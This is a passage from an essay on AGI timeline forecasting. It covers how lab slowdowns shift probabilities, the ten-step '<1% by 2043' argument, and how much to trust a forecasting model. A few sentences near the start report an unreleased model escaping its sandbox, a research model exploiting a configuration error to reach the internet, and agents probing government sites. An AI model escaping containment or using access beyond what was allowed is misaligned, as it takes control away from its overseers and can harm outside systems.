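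If F(*t*) is the conditional forecast, *s* is the probability of a deliberate slowdown and *L* is the delay it causes, then

P(AGI by *D*) = (1 − *s*) × F(*D*) + *s* × F(*D* − *L*).

The 90% date depends heavily on how long a delay lasts. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030. A five-month delay, even if it were sure to happen, would move that date only to September 2030. A 15% chance of a 20-year delay starting now would move it to about 2047, because the probability would stay at or below 85% until the end of 2046, however steep the conditional curve is.

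The slowdowns of 2026 were short. OpenAI paused some of its training twice. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, early evidence that its coming model Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level the company classes as critical. The August pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of the company's reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

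KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports the second pause, in September. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. This condition had no time limit, so the pause could have lasted for years. It ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but had not met the company's standard for unauthorised behaviour. By the start of December, Astra's successor was one of the two models at the top of Epoch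 AI's index.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off a pretraining run by six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect.

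In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models and added that "progress will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would, among other things, bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve the next ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

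Lifland calculated the effect of both waits. If companies had to observe the longer one from January 2027, even for every small improvement to a model, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI starts to improve itself, so the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. Lifland's figures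 are smaller, presumably because a company can go on working with its older models during each wait.

Delays like these could decide whether a forecast for 2027 comes true, since five months would push an arrival in autumn 2027 into 2028. They would hardly change a forecast for 2040.

Apart from the permanent stops discussed earlier, delaying AGI by decades would take a war that destroyed the chip factories or an international agreement. Lifland would welcome an agreement because he doesn't believe that companies are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. He wants an immediate pause and then a slowdown of many years, negotiated with China. He is also one of the forecasters who expect the most dramatic events in 2027. His policy would prevent those events, but he assumes in his forecast that nobody adopts it.

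Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But under his proposal, a government agency could delay AI substantially. In 2025 he said that a country of geniuses would "almost certainly" exist by 2030. Being that sure now requires some confidence that no agency would use this power for long. One company's two pauses, each lasting two weeks or less while its competitors carried on, are weak evidence of what governments would do after a serious accident.

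### Ten requirements multiplied together

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders applied the same kind of multiplication to a specific date and got a probability below 1%. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%. Neither Allyn-Feuer nor Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, thought AGI impossible or even unlikely in the long run. They listed ten things that have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones do.

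| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
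| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI's own warnings or failures don't delay it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The last five rows alone multiply to 38%. So with these figures, AGI would have less than an even chance by 2043 even if the technology were certain to be ready. The estimates are rough. For the last row, for example, the two men assumed one depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and an even chance that a depression would delay AGI past 2043.

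The result is low partly because the event is defined strictly. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in use on a large scale, including for physical work. AGI defined as AI that can do virtually all cognitive work doesn't require the robots or the huge expansion of factories. Removing those two rows raises the product to 1.4%.

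The cost of running AGI has the largest effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure, and that hardware would improve at most a hundredfold. They were very unsure, and gave only an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. Someone who trusted Cotra's figure might give this step a 90% chance instead of 16%, which would raise the overall probability from 1.4% to about 8%.

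A critic who replied to the paper also objected to the structure of its method. The critic compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. Exceptional progress in one area can make up for poor progress in another. Suppose that AGI needs a total improvement of five powers of ten, that better algorithms are equally likely to contribute one, two, three, four or five of them, and that better hardware is equally likely to contribute none, one, two, three or four. The chance of getting at least three from algorithms and at least two from hardware is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. But the chance that the total reaches five is 60%, because it does so in 15 of the 25 combinations.

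The two men replied that they had not treated the steps as independent, because each probability already assumed success in the earlier steps. They also expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's. This answers the objection about independence, but not the objection that the steps are too strict. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all ten things happen, but AGI might arrive without all ten. The critic conceded that the paper combines hardware and software in its cost estimate, so the example of the two improvements applies less to that row than to others. Robots are a better example, because an AI that could do research but not physical work would fail the fourth step, yet might then design the robots.

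They also disagreed about how quickly an AI could learn. The critic pointed out that thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once, so the AI need not take 20 years to learn what a person learns in 20. The reply was that practice in the real world is slow and expensive. Companies can simulate billions of miles of driving, yet they still had to put fleets of cars on the road, and their systems learned more slowly than teenagers do.

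The number of steps also matters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 90% each come to 35%. It is just as easy to write a list that produces high odds. If ten independent routes to AGI each have a 37% chance of success by *D*, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice the routes would share chips, methods and investors, so they would tend to fail together. A long list of routes is therefore a poor basis for near-certainty, just as a long list of requirements is a poor basis for near-impossibility.

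### How far to trust the argument

A forecaster may have a model that gives AGI a 99% chance by *D* and still doubt the model. With 90% trust in it, and a 50% chance of AGI by *D* if it is wrong, the overall probability is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 94%.

The chance of no AGI has risen from 1% to 6%, and five sixths of that 6% comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The next table shows how the result depends on the two guesses.

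| Trust in the model | 20% if it is wrong | 50% if it is wrong | 80% if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| 75% | 79% | 87% | 94% |

Suppose the chance of AGI by a given date is 50% if a model is wrong. Even if the model gives exactly 100%, a forecaster would need 98% confidence in it to reach 99% overall. Refining a model that already gives such a high figure doesn't help much. Turchin's formula puts the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2045 at less than one in ten trillion. If he allowed only a 1% chance that the formula is wrong, with even odds on AGI in that case, the chance of no AGI by 2045 would be 0.5%, at least 50 billion times as large.

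Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made this kind of adjustment when he lowered his model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. With a fallback of 50%, that implies about 75% trust in the model. This seems about right, since it turned out three months later that the model's probability for the acceleration METR reported had been less than 4%.

Another reason for modesty is that Demski said his views on timing had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. Each set of arguments persuaded him when he heard it, so being persuaded was not good evidence that an argument was correct.

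Toby Ord argues from such disagreements that forecasts should generally be broad. Well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years, and they bring knowledge from different fields that no single person can fully judge. A forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates, he says, must think it very unlikely that equally capable people are right where the forecaster is wrong, although that happens half the time. He adds that many of the experts have broad forecasts themselves, including some whom people associate with a single year.

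Ord's main example is Kokotajlo. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. By American presidential term, the probability of arrival was 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Ord thought a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had almost no idea when such AI would arrive, and he considered that a better summary than "four years".

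Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He therefore leaves a 10% chance that such AI will take more than a century, so his probability that it has arrived does not reach 90% until the 2120s.

His argument is strongest against anyone who is nearly certain of an early date. If a forecaster gives 10% weight to a view on which AGI by *D* has a 40% chance, the overall probability cannot exceed 94%, even if the chance is 100% on every other view. To reach 99% overall, the chance on that minority view would have to be at least 90%. But he assumes that the people who disagree are about equally likely to be right, and new evidence can change that. Kokotajlo's dates have moved earlier since Ord wrote, and in August his 80% interval for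 the easier milestone of an Automated Coder was just over three years wide. Someone who finds METR's November evidence convincing has a reason to narrow the forecast, but not to ignore everyone who reads that evidence differently.

Ryan Greenblatt accepted Ord's apparent thesis but replied that most people who work on AI risk should still plan for early dates. He put the chance that AI research will be fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that work aimed at an early arrival does more good because fewer people are doing it now, the dangers are greater if AI comes soon, and a world that resembles today's is easier to plan for. He also expects such work to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks that work aimed at a late arrival tends to carry over less well if AI comes early.

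If AGI has a 25% chance of coming early, and an hour's work does four times as much good in that case, then preparing for early arrival is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, compared with 0.75 for preparing for a later date. Early preparation is worth more even though early arrival is only a third as likely. Ord agrees that governments should prepare for early arrival but thinks specialists may already be focusing on it too much. He estimates a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Neither argument depends on certainty about a date, and a company or government can, without contradiction, prepare for AGI in 2028 and believe that it will probably come later.
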